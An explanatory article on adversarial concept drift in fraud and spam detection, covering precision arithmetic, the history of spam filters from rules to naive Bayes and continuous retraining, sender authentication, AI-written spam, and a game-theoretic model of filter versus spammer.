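# Adversarial Concept Drift in Fraud, Spam and Abuse Detection

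## Concept drift when an opponent causes it

Adversarial concept drift is a change in the data reaching a fraud, spam or abuse detector, caused by opponents adapting to that detector. A spammer who finds that a filter blocks the word "viagra" writes "v.ia.g.ra" instead. A card thief whose large purchases keep failing tries small ones. Email providers, banks, social networks and, more recently, AI companies all run detectors that learn from past examples, and they face people with a strong interest in making new cases unlike those examples.

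### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a learned model that assigns each case, such as an email or a payment, to a class, here malicious or legitimate. It uses features, which are measured properties of the case, such as whether an email contains a certain word, the amount of a payment, or the age of an account. Engineers build a classifier by collecting past cases with their labels, which record each case's class, and fitting a rule that reproduces the labels from the features. The rule usually produces a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system blocks a case or sends it to an investigator.

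A false positive is a legitimate case that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious case that it lets through. They are rarely equally harmful. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, from the early 2000s, points out that a missed spam message causes slight irritation, while a legitimate message deleted at the mail server may vanish without a trace. How much worse the lost message is depends on the user, and one group of researchers Fawcett cites tried counting a false positive as 1, 10 and 100 times as bad as a false negative.

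Operators track recall, the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious. When malicious cases are rare, a classifier can have good recall but very poor precision.

If 0.1% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a classifier with a recall of 80% flags 800 of the 1,000 frauds and misses 200. If its false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that it flags, is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Investigators then receive 10,790 alerts, of which 800 are correct. Precision is therefore about 7.4%, with twelve or thirteen legitimate payments flagged for every fraud found.

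In general, with π for the share of fraud, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Because π is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the example only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 44%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here because this classifier scores 99.0%, while one that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

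The 0.1% is close to real figures. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses a public test set of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% are fraudulent. At the same error rates, that share gives a precision of about 12%. The share also changes over time. Fawcett combined two mail archives from 2002 and estimated that spam made up between 67% and 99% of messages, depending on the week. If the share of fraud in the payment example halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, precision would fall to about 3.8%, even if the classifier and the fraudsters' methods stayed the same.

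### What drifts

A case has features x and a label y, and the joint distribution Pₜ(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a case with those features and that label at time t. Concept drift is a change in this distribution, so that Pₛ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ(x, y) for two times s and t. The joint distribution is the product P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is the distribution of the features and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the features. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines drift this way and sorts it into types by which of these two factors changes.

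A change in P(x) alone, called "virtual" drift, means that the mix of cases has changed but the right answer for each kind of case has not. One example is a weather model trained on autumn data that now receives winter data. A change in P(y | x), called "real" drift, means that the same features now call for a different answer. Gama and colleagues (2013) give the example of someone who follows an online news stream and whose interests shift, so that different articles count as interesting even though the incoming articles stay the same. P(x) and P(y | x) can also change at the same time.

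Fraud does not fit these labels well. Khan and Sadaoui classify fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, while *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, classifies the evolving behaviour of malware as real drift. The second classification seems better. Suppose that 10,000 of the million payments are legitimate transfers of one kind, and that 10 of the 1,000 frauds also take this form. A payment of this kind then has a 0.1% probability of being fraudulent. If 500 of the other fraudsters switch to it, that probability, P(y | x), rises nearly fiftyfold to 4.9%. The share of all payments that are of this kind rises only from 1.00% to 1.05%, so P(x) also changes, but by an amount that an ordinary busy weekend could hide.

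### When the classifier is the cause

An opponent's behaviour is more naturally described by a different split of the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). A fraudster controls P(x | malicious), which describes what malicious cases look like. Adversarial drift is a change in Pₜ(x | malicious) that depends on the classifier deployed at the time, so a different classifier would have led to a different change.

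Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks by which to tell this from ordinary drift:

- Only the malicious class moves.
- The movement depends on the deployed model, because the attacker studies that model before trying to get past it.
- The movement aims to defeat that model.

They add that the drift is relevant only if the model's performance falls. A clumsy evasion attempt changes the data, but it isn't relevant drift if the classifier still catches it.

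Their toy example shows how drift can depend on the defender's model. Every legitimate case has two features equal to 1, and every malicious case has both equal to 0. If the classifier checks only the first feature, an attacker who probes it learns to change that one, but probing can't reveal whether the second carries any information. If the classifier checks both, the attacker learns to set both to 1, and malicious cases become identical to legitimate ones. The attacker and the starting data are the same in both versions, so the defender's choice of model determines how the malicious cases change and whether they can still be detected.

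In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. They observed that existing learners built for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier. Retraining, which means fitting the classifier again on newer data, is treated in these methods as a way to keep up with change, but when there is an opponent, the retrained classifier also causes the next change.

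Opponents can attack a deployed classifier or the data used to train one. In evasion, they change a malicious case so that the deployed classifier classifies it as legitimate, without altering the classifier itself. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations of evasion against spam filters to 2004. In poisoning, they place misleading examples in the data from which engineers will train a classifier, so the damage appears only after training. NIST dates the discovery of poisoning attacks on spam classification to 2008.

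It is hard to measure from recorded data how much evasion harms a classifier that nobody updates. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that the usual datasets cannot show adversarial drift, since any attackers in them were reacting to some other model. They therefore simulated an attacker that submits probes to the classifier, keeps the ones that pass, discards any that look borderline, and generates an attack by blending and slightly varying the rest. The attack began halfway through a stream of 20,000 cases. They ran the simulation on four datasets: synthetic points, mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing web pages and handwritten digits.

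A classifier left unchanged averaged between 68.9% and 74.3% accuracy. Since those averages include the first half, before the attack, accuracy during the attack must have been around 50%, no better than guessing on a stream that was half malicious. Retraining with immediate labels for every case kept the average between 93.8% and 97.7%. A drift detector that needed no labels and checked for cases the classifier was uncertain about missed the attack on all four datasets.

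These numbers show what a capable attacker could do, but they are little evidence of how often real attackers succeed. The simulated attacker deliberately avoided the region the detector was monitoring. Half the stream was malicious, whereas perhaps one in a thousand real payments is fraudulent. The legitimate class did not change because the simulation kept drawing it from the same pool, so the experiment assumed that only the malicious class moves and did not test that claim.

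### Cases that test the definition

In a spam archive from 2002, Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year, and presumed that it would do so every year. This is ordinary drift, because the spammers would have made the same seasonal change with no filter in place. The rapid decline of the "Nigerian money" scam after police arrested the people behind it was also ordinary drift, as was the worldwide surge of spam in 2002, when many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Fawcett treats the arms race with filters as a separate cause of drift, which seems right, though one message can show both kinds. For example, a spammer may run a Christmas campaign and misspell "christmas" to get past the filter.

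When legitimate buyers start using a new mobile wallet, the legitimate class changes, which is ordinary drift. Fraudsters then start using the wallet too. The drift becomes adversarial if they came because the bank's classifier has few labelled wallet payments to learn from and lets more fraud through, but not if they just followed the customers. The bank's records show the same rise in wallet fraud in either case.

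Holiday shopping and the COVID-19 pandemic both changed how customers spend, without anyone trying to deceive a bank. But honest customers can also react to a classifier. Someone whose bank has blocked a large transfer may send it in two halves next time. That change depends on the deployed model and is even meant to get past it, but it falls outside the definition of adversarial drift because the customer is not malicious.

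Data can depend on the deployed model in many situations where nobody is attacking it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this dependence, in which the data distribution is written as D(θ), a function of the deployed model θ. In one of its examples, a navigation system recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest, although none of them are trying to defeat the system.

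Drift is not adversarial when a fraudster changes method for reasons unrelated to the classifier, because it would have happened under any classifier. For example, a card thief may run out of numbers stolen from one shop and buy a batch from another, with different cardholders and spending patterns. Only the malicious class has changed, and recall may collapse. Similarly, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions and adaptation to different environments as sources of drift in malware, alongside techniques for disguising the code. In the short run the defender may not care whether drift is adversarial, since retraining is a sensible response either way. But once the bank has retrained, the thief has no particular reason to change again, whereas an opponent who was evading the old model will start trying to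 evade the new one.

The mark that only the malicious class changes is the hardest of the three to apply literally. *ADAPT* attributes drift in malware detection to both malicious and benign software, since ordinary applications also gain features and adopt new programming interfaces. Both classes drift in payments too. The mark fits the part of the drift that opponents cause, but almost never the whole stream.

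### Why the data alone often cannot settle it

The definition rests on a counterfactual: what would the malicious cases have looked like under another classifier? A bank's records come from the classifier that the bank actually ran. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, who hold that real drift is rarely all of one kind, write the data at time t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

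where D(θ) is the population's response to the deployed model, Pₜ is everything that would have changed anyway, such as seasons and policy, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportion. The defender observes only the left-hand side. Without further assumptions, many combinations of the terms on the right fit it equally well.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried to separate the components by experiment. They found that standard drift detectors can detect a change but cannot determine whether the model caused it. Their own test temporarily replaces the classifier's predictions with a fixed pattern based on the values of a feature, then reverses the pattern at intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more or less common depending on how they have been classified, the model is causing drift. The method mostly worked on artificial streams but failed on the card payments, a failure the researchers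 attributed to the rarity of fraud. They had to add the feedback to the payment data artificially because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed model-caused drift. The method also requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose, so a bank would have to approve payments it believed to be fraudulent and block customers it believed to be honest.

Labels would at least help to show that fraud had moved, but in card fraud they arrive days or weeks late, and until then the bank has only the features. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) injected artificial drift into about 590,000 transactions and monitored them without labels. The monitor detected every change that altered the features and none that altered only P(y | x), because a monitor that uses only x cannot detect a change that leaves P(x) the same. Real fraudsters seldom leave P(x) exactly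 the same, but they may shift it by only a twentieth of a percentage point, as the 500 who switched to another kind of transfer did.

The motive for a change is sometimes clear from the cases themselves. Spelling a word "v.ia.g.ra" doesn't help the reader, and the HTML comments that spammers inserted in the middle of words were invisible on the screen, so their only plausible purpose was to defeat a filter. Payments seldom contain such evidence. If a fraudster switches to smaller amounts, the payment records show the change but not the reason for it. To learn the reason, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the date the bank changed its model, an arrest, or the fraudster's own account.

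## Email spam filters and the spread of continuous retraining

According to the textbook chapter *Spam and Online Fraud*, spam was the first online abuse that users could report and the first that anyone used machine learning to fight. Within a few years of 2002, filters that relearn from incoming mail replaced hand-written rules.

### Rules

Early spam was easy to recognise from its header, the part of a message that records its sender, subject and route. Fawcett recalls subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages addressed to "Undisclosed_recipients". A single header rule could block these. Filters then began to scan the body for words like "viagra" and phrases like "click here".

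Such rules worked well at first. Graham (2002), a programmer, spent about six months writing them. In *A Plan for Spam*, he reported that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, though it also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, combined about 800 rules. Each rule that matched a message changed the message's score, and a total above 5 usually marked it as spam. But anyone could download the filter, and spammers routinely installed it to test their messages, according to Cormack's research review, *Email Spam Filtering* (2008). Rules also failed in ways their writers did not foresee. Cormack once wrote a rule to block a flood of bounced messages that quoted his address without his name. The rule also blocked an embassy's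 reply about a visa application, because the embassy had removed his name when it quoted his inquiry.

Someone had to write a new rule for every new spamming trick. As late as 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described the only remedy in use as "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier".

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up the evidence of words

Graham's alternative was to have the filter learn which words indicate spam. Two papers at a 1998 conference had already proposed this, but the better of their two filters caught only 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) blames these results partly on the filter's small training set, which had 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, and partly on the fact that it ignored the headers.

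Graham started with about 4,000 messages of each class. For each word, he computed

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G),

where b and g count how often the word occurs in the spam and in the legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two collections. Doubling g makes every word look slightly more innocent, which reduces false positives. He also kept p between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could settle the matter.

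Bayes' rule then combines the words w₁ to wₙ of a new message:

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | legitimate)] × … × [P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | legitimate)].

The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently within each class. Graham left out the first factor, the overall odds of spam, and used p/(1 − p) for each word's ratio. In his mail, "sex" had a p of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1, and "sexy" had a p of 0.99, or 99 to 1. Multiplied together, these give odds of about 3,200 to 1, a probability of 99.97%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. "Sex" adds 3.5, "sexy" adds 4.6, and a word with a p of 0.01 subtracts 4.6.

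Graham's filter combined the spam probabilities of only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and blocked a message if the combined probability exceeded 0.9. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives.

The independence assumption does fail. A later version of the filter, which distinguished capitals from small letters, blocked a legitimate message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The filter counted each capitalized word as separate evidence of spam, although they all resulted from the sender's one unusual choice.

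### Broken words and innocent padding

Some filters countered broken-up words such as "v.ia.g.ra" by removing stray punctuation and false HTML tags before analyzing the text, and by counting them as further evidence of spam. Graham's filter ignored HTML comments, so a word split by a comment was rejoined.

Misspellings were not much of a problem for a filter that learned. A spammer who types a zero for the letter "o" escapes a rule that looks for the correct spelling. But once the filter has trained on a few such messages, the new spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because legitimate correspondents almost never use it. Early in 2003 Graham noted that spammers were aggressively breaking up and misspelling words, and that he still had no trouble catching their messages.

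Spammers can pad a message with innocent words to lower the combined odds that it is spam. In Graham's mail "perl" and "python", the names of two programming languages, each had a p of 0.01. If a spammer adds both to the message with "sex" and "sexy", the odds fall from 3,200 to 1 to about 1 to 3, and the message gets through. But the spammer has to know which words are innocent for this recipient. Random English words mostly have a p near 0.5, so they are not among the fifteen words the filter counts, and Graham assigned a nearly neutral 0.4 to words the filter had never seen. He pointed out that a filter that counted every word would be much easier to fool, because a large block of random text could outweigh the sales pitch. Researchers went on to study how a spammer might choose the best words and how many test messages that takes.

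Graham's improved filter also recorded where a word appeared. "Free" had a spam probability of 0.98 in a subject line and 0.65 in the body. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003 he received about 1,750 spams, and four got through. One was of a type he had predicted the previous August, with a few neutral words and a link. It invited him to look at somebody's new homepage, which was an advertisement for a porn site. Such a message contains little evidence for the filter to use, but Graham was consoled that it also leaves the spammer little room to sell anything.

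He got five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, but he did not trust that rate because the sample was so small. All these figures come from one programmer's mailbox, and he said that spammers had not yet seriously tried to defeat statistical filters at the time.

### Spam as it arrives in a mailbox

Most researchers trained filters on one part of a fixed collection of messages and tested them on another. Fawcett argued that this static text classification covered only part of the problem, because the amount and content of spam in a working mailbox keep changing.

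Fawcett's estimate that spam made up between 67% and 99% of mail, depending on the week, is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines two people's mail. The spam is what Paul Wouters received in 2002, about 146 messages a week, and the legitimate mail is what Fawcett had saved, about 12 messages a week. Spam's share varied even more in one real mailbox, though that was measured by day rather than by week. Kristian Eide counted his own mail for a month and found a daily spam share between 32% and 90%.

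A change of that size matters to a naive Bayes filter. Suppose the words in a message give odds of 9 to 1 that it is spam, which matches Graham's threshold of 0.9. If 32% of that day's mail is spam, including this share in Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 81%. If the share is 90%, the probability rises to 98.8%. Graham had left the share out because it changed from hour to hour in his mail, which made any fixed value worthless. It also affects comparisons between filters, since one that does better than another on a collection with 80% spam may do worse on one with 40%.

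Fawcett then tested, week by week, whether each term in Wouters's spam appeared more often than its yearly average would predict. "Click" and "free" came and went all year. "Lagos" and "beneficiary" burst together in week 18, during a run of Nigerian money scams, and a set of words advertising pornographic videos did so in weeks 31 and 32. His test allows one false alarm in a hundred, so over 52 weeks a word could have up to a 40% chance of at least one burst by luck alone, but luck is unlikely to explain why several words from one scam burst in the same week.

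By summer, a filter left unchanged since January would face both new campaigns and new ways of disguising words. Fawcett suggested putting less effort into learning algorithms and more into features that survive distortion. He also suggested updating filters faster to keep up with spammers.

### How retraining became routine

Graham's essay already described a way to update filters continuously. Each user would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and every deletion would add a labelled message to that user's own collection. *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, reports that POPFile, a free filter of this type, reached 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. These figures come from one person's experience, and accuracy does not distinguish missed spam from legitimate mail marked as spam.

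Graham also expected personal filters to make it harder for spammers to test their messages. A spammer can test a message against a copy of a shared filter before sending it. If everyone's filter is different, the spammer has to do a real mailing to test each change.

From 2005 to 2007 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search and filtering systems on common data, ran a spam track in which filters kept learning during the test. Each filter took messages in order, and after scoring one it received the true label and updated itself before scoring the next. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, entered filters that used every overlapping string of four characters as a feature, which gives some protection against altered spelling because "v1agra" still contains "agra".

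TREC's public collection for 2007 held 75,419 messages, two thirds of them spam. TREC measures error as the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. When Sculley and Wachman's three filters received a label after every message, their error was about 0.01%. When the labels stopped after the first 10,000 messages, it rose to about 0.022%. On a private collection, stopping the labels made the error between four and fourteen times as large.

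Sculley and Wachman took this as evidence of measurable drift. But some of the difference must come from having fewer labels, since a filter that learns from 75,000 messages should beat one that learns from 10,000 even if spam never changes. Another result suggests that the choice of labels matters more than the number. A filter that could request up to 1,000 labels when it was uncertain reached 0.0144%, better than any filter given the first 10,000. Sculley and Wachman also called the main test unrealistic because no real user labels every message.

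Large mail providers pool spam reports from many users. Spammers send the same message to many people, so one report can protect everyone who has not received it yet. Cormack reasons that, in the ideal case, only one copy gets through, however many are sent. In practice, a spammer can send thousands of copies before anyone reports the first, and can vary each copy slightly so that they don't match. Users also make mistakes. In one study Cormack cites, Hotmail users misjudged 3% of a random selection of their own mail. Some reports are deliberately false, which is a form of poisoning.

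The TREC data can be used to check whether pooling users' mail reduces accuracy. Sculley and Wachman trained filters on the mail of a subset of users and again on everybody's mail. Errors on the subset's own messages were almost the same, between 0.010% and 0.019% in both cases. On other people's messages, the filters trained only on the subset had much higher errors, about 1.8%. So a shared filter seems to lose little accuracy, at least on recorded mail. Because spammers can't test messages against a filter when the mail is already recorded, the experiment doesn't test Graham's argument that a shared filter is easier to probe.

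### Whether filters need constant retraining

By 2009, the common wisdom was that a spam filter had to learn from recent mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested this on two people's mailboxes. They trained the filter on one month's mail at a time, using progressively older months, and tested it each time on mail from the final month.

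In the first mailbox, the error was 0.02% when the filter was trained on the most recent month of mail, 0.2% when the training mail was about six months old, and 0.1% when it was about seven months old. In the second, the error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, and the uncertainty around those figures, from 0.005% to 0.05%, was larger than the increase. The researchers concluded that a filter trained on older mail can sometimes remain acceptable, but warned that they had tested only one type of classifier on two mailboxes.

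In early runs, a filter trained on new spam and old legitimate mail did worse than one trained on old mail of both kinds. It caught nearly all the spam but flagged a rapidly growing share of the legitimate messages. It had learned to tell new messages from old ones, using clues such as mail server names and the time zone label for summer time. Removing those clues eliminated this effect. Any operator who gets fresh labels for only one class, for instance from addresses set up to attract spam, can have the same problem.

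If labels are expensive and constant retraining is not always necessary, it helps to know when to retrain. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) built a system that detected when retraining was needed. They worked on spam blogs, fake blogs that copy text from elsewhere to push other sites up the search rankings. Five classifiers each used a different aspect of a blog, such as its words or outgoing links, and the system combined their outputs into one decision. A spammer who changes one aspect fools one classifier, which then starts to disagree with the rest. After every 100 blogs, the system measured how often each pair of classifiers agreed. If any pair's agreement had fallen below 95% of its original level, the system retrained, using the combined decisions as labels.

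| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Classifiers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93% | 0 |
| Only the classifier in the most disagreeing pairs | 94.9% | about 7 |
| Every classifier in a disagreeing pair | 95.0% | about 18 |
| All five, every time | 95.1% | 65 |

Seven retrainings did almost as well as 65. True labels still helped, raising the accuracy of constant retraining to 96.4%.

The experiment is a weak test of drift, however. Chinavle and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and tested them on 1,500 from 2006 in random order, so the data changed once, between training and testing, rather than continuously. Part of that change was not caused by spammers, because the 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already removed the obvious spam, and the 2006 blogs came from a different type of source. The researchers also acknowledge that classifiers can agree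 and all be wrong. If a new trick fools most of them at once, agreement stays high, and any retraining would teach them the mistake.

### Text models that withstand altered spelling

Retraining handles a new misspelling after some examples have arrived. RETVec, a vectorizer that Google built for its text classifiers, is meant to handle it the first time it appears. A vectorizer is the part of a text model that turns words into lists of numbers. Many vectorizers rely on a fixed vocabulary, so they treat "v1agra" as an unknown word or split it into unfamiliar fragments.

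Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, write each of a word's first 16 characters as 24 binary digits, then use a small neural network to compress the resulting 384 digits into 256 numbers. To train the network, they took 88.8 million words from 157 languages and made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with random insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps. The training pulls versions of the same word together and pushes different words apart, so a misspelled word ends up near the original. In tests with typing errors in 20% of the words, classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than those using other vectorizers. The tests used news, product reviews and spoken-style commands, but no spam.

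Google (2023) reports that switching its Gmail spam classifier to RETVec improved the detection rate by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. If the first figure means that the detection rate rose to 1.38 times its old value, the old rate was at most 72.5%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. That would be surprisingly low for Gmail, unless the classifier sees only the mail that earlier checks let through. The figure may instead mean that the classifier missed 38% less spam. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which meaning is intended.

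### Checking the sender

The basic email protocol dates from 1982 and lets senders write whatever they like in the "From" line. Three later additions address this. SPF lets domain owners list the servers allowed to send their mail, DKIM lets them sign each message cryptographically, and DMARC lets them tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. In 2008, Cormack found that SPF and DKIM were far from universal and that their effect was still unknown.

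*Spam and Online Fraud* describes all three as optional. This is true of them as internet standards, but large providers can still insist on them, and since February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. A spammer can comply by registering a domain and signing everything correctly, but then cannot forge a bank's domain so easily, and complaints accumulate against a domain that the filter can recognise next time. Authentication results and domain history are useful features partly because they are harder for spammers to vary than words. In the second of the 2009 mailboxes, a filter that used only headers did nearly as well as one that used whole messages, while one that used only the body did much worse.

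### Spam written by language models

Graham predicted in 2002 that if filters began matching identical messages, spammers would generate each copy from a template. Language models now vary the text far better than templates do. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the email security company's study, with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, of unsolicited and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, language models were writing 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer.

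Nobody can be certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given email, so the researchers trained detectors and measured their false-positive rate on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which was almost certainly written by people. This method assumes that human spammers in 2025 still write as they did in 2022, but their writing may have drifted. The sample consists of mail that Barracuda caught, so the AI-written share of the spam that got through could be higher or lower.

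The machine-written messages were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they were no more urgent. Some were rewordings of a single message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which version passed the filters and drew the most clicks. So far, attackers seem to be using AI to carry out an old technique with less effort. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is not worried as long as AI-generated spam remains text.

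### How well filtering has held

Google advertises that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. To calculate such a rate, a provider has to know how much spam it missed, which depends heavily on people's judgements. Cormack collected measurements of how reliable those judgements are. One researcher carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three of them, or 0.16%. Volunteers judging messages on a website disagreed with each other about 10% of the time. Both disagreement rates are higher than a miss rate of 0.1%. In 2007, when the best TREC filters misclassified about one message in a thousand, Sculley and Wachman doubted that human labels were consistent enough to measure further progress.

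Cormack warned that many widely held beliefs about how well filters work had no evidence behind them, and that a great deal of money depended on which methods people believed in. The warning applies equally to a provider's advertising and to the pessimistic belief, also common in 2008, that filters become obsolete as fast as people invent them. The 2009 mailbox study is one of the few direct tests of how quickly an unchanged filter decays, and in one of its two mailboxes the filter hardly decayed.

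Filtering has not made spammers give up, although Graham hoped it would. *Spam and Online Fraud* cites an estimate that 45.6% of all email is still spam. If a filter blocks 99% of a campaign, the spammer must send a hundred times as many messages to reach the same number of people, but extra messages cost almost nothing.

A small recent test suggests that a high overall block rate can hide a weakness against low-volume phishing. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* examined how three mail services handled 63 phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4o. According to Teesside University, Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also flagged between 58% and 66% of legitimate emails written by AI, so it barely distinguished between the two. Sixty-three messages are too few to rank the services or to trigger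 defences that rely on volume, such as pooled reports and matching copies. Without those defences, a filter has little more than the text and the sender to go on, as it does when an attacker writes to one finance director at a time.

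## A spam filter and a spammer modelled as a game

Graham thought padding would mostly fail because a spammer cannot know which words are innocent for a particular recipient. Dalvi and colleagues instead assumed, in their 2004 model, that the spammer knows every detail of the filter and that the filter's designer knows how much each change to a message reduces the spammer's gain. Both sides calculate their best move.

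### What each player wants

Each player has utilities, numbers that express how much the player values each outcome. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for every spam message that got through and nothing for one that the filter caught. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false positive, depending on the run.

These numbers fix the filter's threshold. Flagging a message has the higher expected utility when

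P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) > (1 + penalty) / 2,

where the penalty is the loss from a false positive. With a penalty of 10, the filter flags a message once the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds have to exceed 500 to 1.

The model assigns a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) to changing feature i of a spam message from xᵢ to xᵢ′, because padding and rewording weaken the sales pitch. The total cost of disguising a message is the sum of the costs of its changes. Legitimate senders are assumed never to alter their messages. The model also includes a cost to the filter for measuring a feature, which matters where measurement takes staff or equipment, but checking an email for a word costs almost nothing.

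### The cheapest disguise

Because a naive Bayes filter adds up the evidence of the words as log odds, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold:

minimise Σ Wᵢ, subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap.

Here Δᵢ is how much a change lowers the log odds, and the gap is how far the message is above the threshold.

Suppose a message's score exceeds the filter's threshold by 3.0, and the spammer knows three innocent words that lower the score by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7, at a cost of 1 each. Adding the first two lowers the score by only 2.6, so the filter still flags the message. Adding all three lowers it by 3.3, which puts the message 0.3 below the threshold. The three words cost 3 and getting through is worth 20, so the spammer adds them and gains 17. If they cost more than 20 in total, the spammer would send the message unchanged and the filter would flag it.

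If adding any word carries the same penalty for the spammer, the spammer can start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate email. With unequal penalties, choosing the best words is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Rounding the log odds makes the problem manageable, and the calculation took about half a second per email in the slowest experiment.

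### How the filter can anticipate the disguise

If a spammer adds no more words than necessary, removing any one of them puts the message back over the threshold. In the example, the disguised message scores 0.3 below the threshold. Without the weakest added word it would score 0.4 above, and without either of the others 0.7 or 1.3 above. The filter can look for words with this property and work out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one that arrived.

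Writing A(x) for the message that the spammer sends in place of x, the filter replaces the old probability of seeing a message x′ among spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The probability of x′ among legitimate mail stays the same.

Suppose that each of the three words occurs in 1% of unaltered spam. The message has eight versions, with or without each word, and all eight reach the filter containing all three. Together they are 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as common in spam as the version that had all three words from the start. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the score rises from 0.3 below the threshold to 13.5 above it. The words added to make the message look innocent are now strong evidence of spam, because few legitimate messages contain all three.

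A long message can have too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only the originals that lack just one of the message's words worked well. In the example, that shortcut would still put the message 5.4 above the threshold.

### The test on a linguistics mailing list

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace words with synonyms from a lexical database. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

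| Spammer's method | Plain filter | Anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the plain filter. The anticipating filter eliminated the effect of the added words but only reduced the effect of the synonyms.

It also flagged fewer legitimate messages. When the spammer added words, it flagged none, compared with two for the plain filter. Dalvi and colleagues explain that this spammer seldom sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks obviously like spam is probably legitimate.

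The same reasoning creates a serious weakness. If a message scores above the old threshold and could easily have been disguised, the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, because the modelled spammer would have disguised it. The anticipating filter would therefore let through any undisguised spam that would have been easy to disguise. The results include no test of the anticipating filter on unaltered spam, which would have revealed this weakness.

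### Why repeated play did not settle

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version of the game, where each change either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has, so the researchers simulated the players taking turns instead.

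In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the real filter on the filter's decisions from the previous round, then disguised the original spam to get past the copy. The real filter used the same copy to predict the disguises. It outperformed a plain filter in every round, but its utility alternated between two values and the game never reached an equilibrium.

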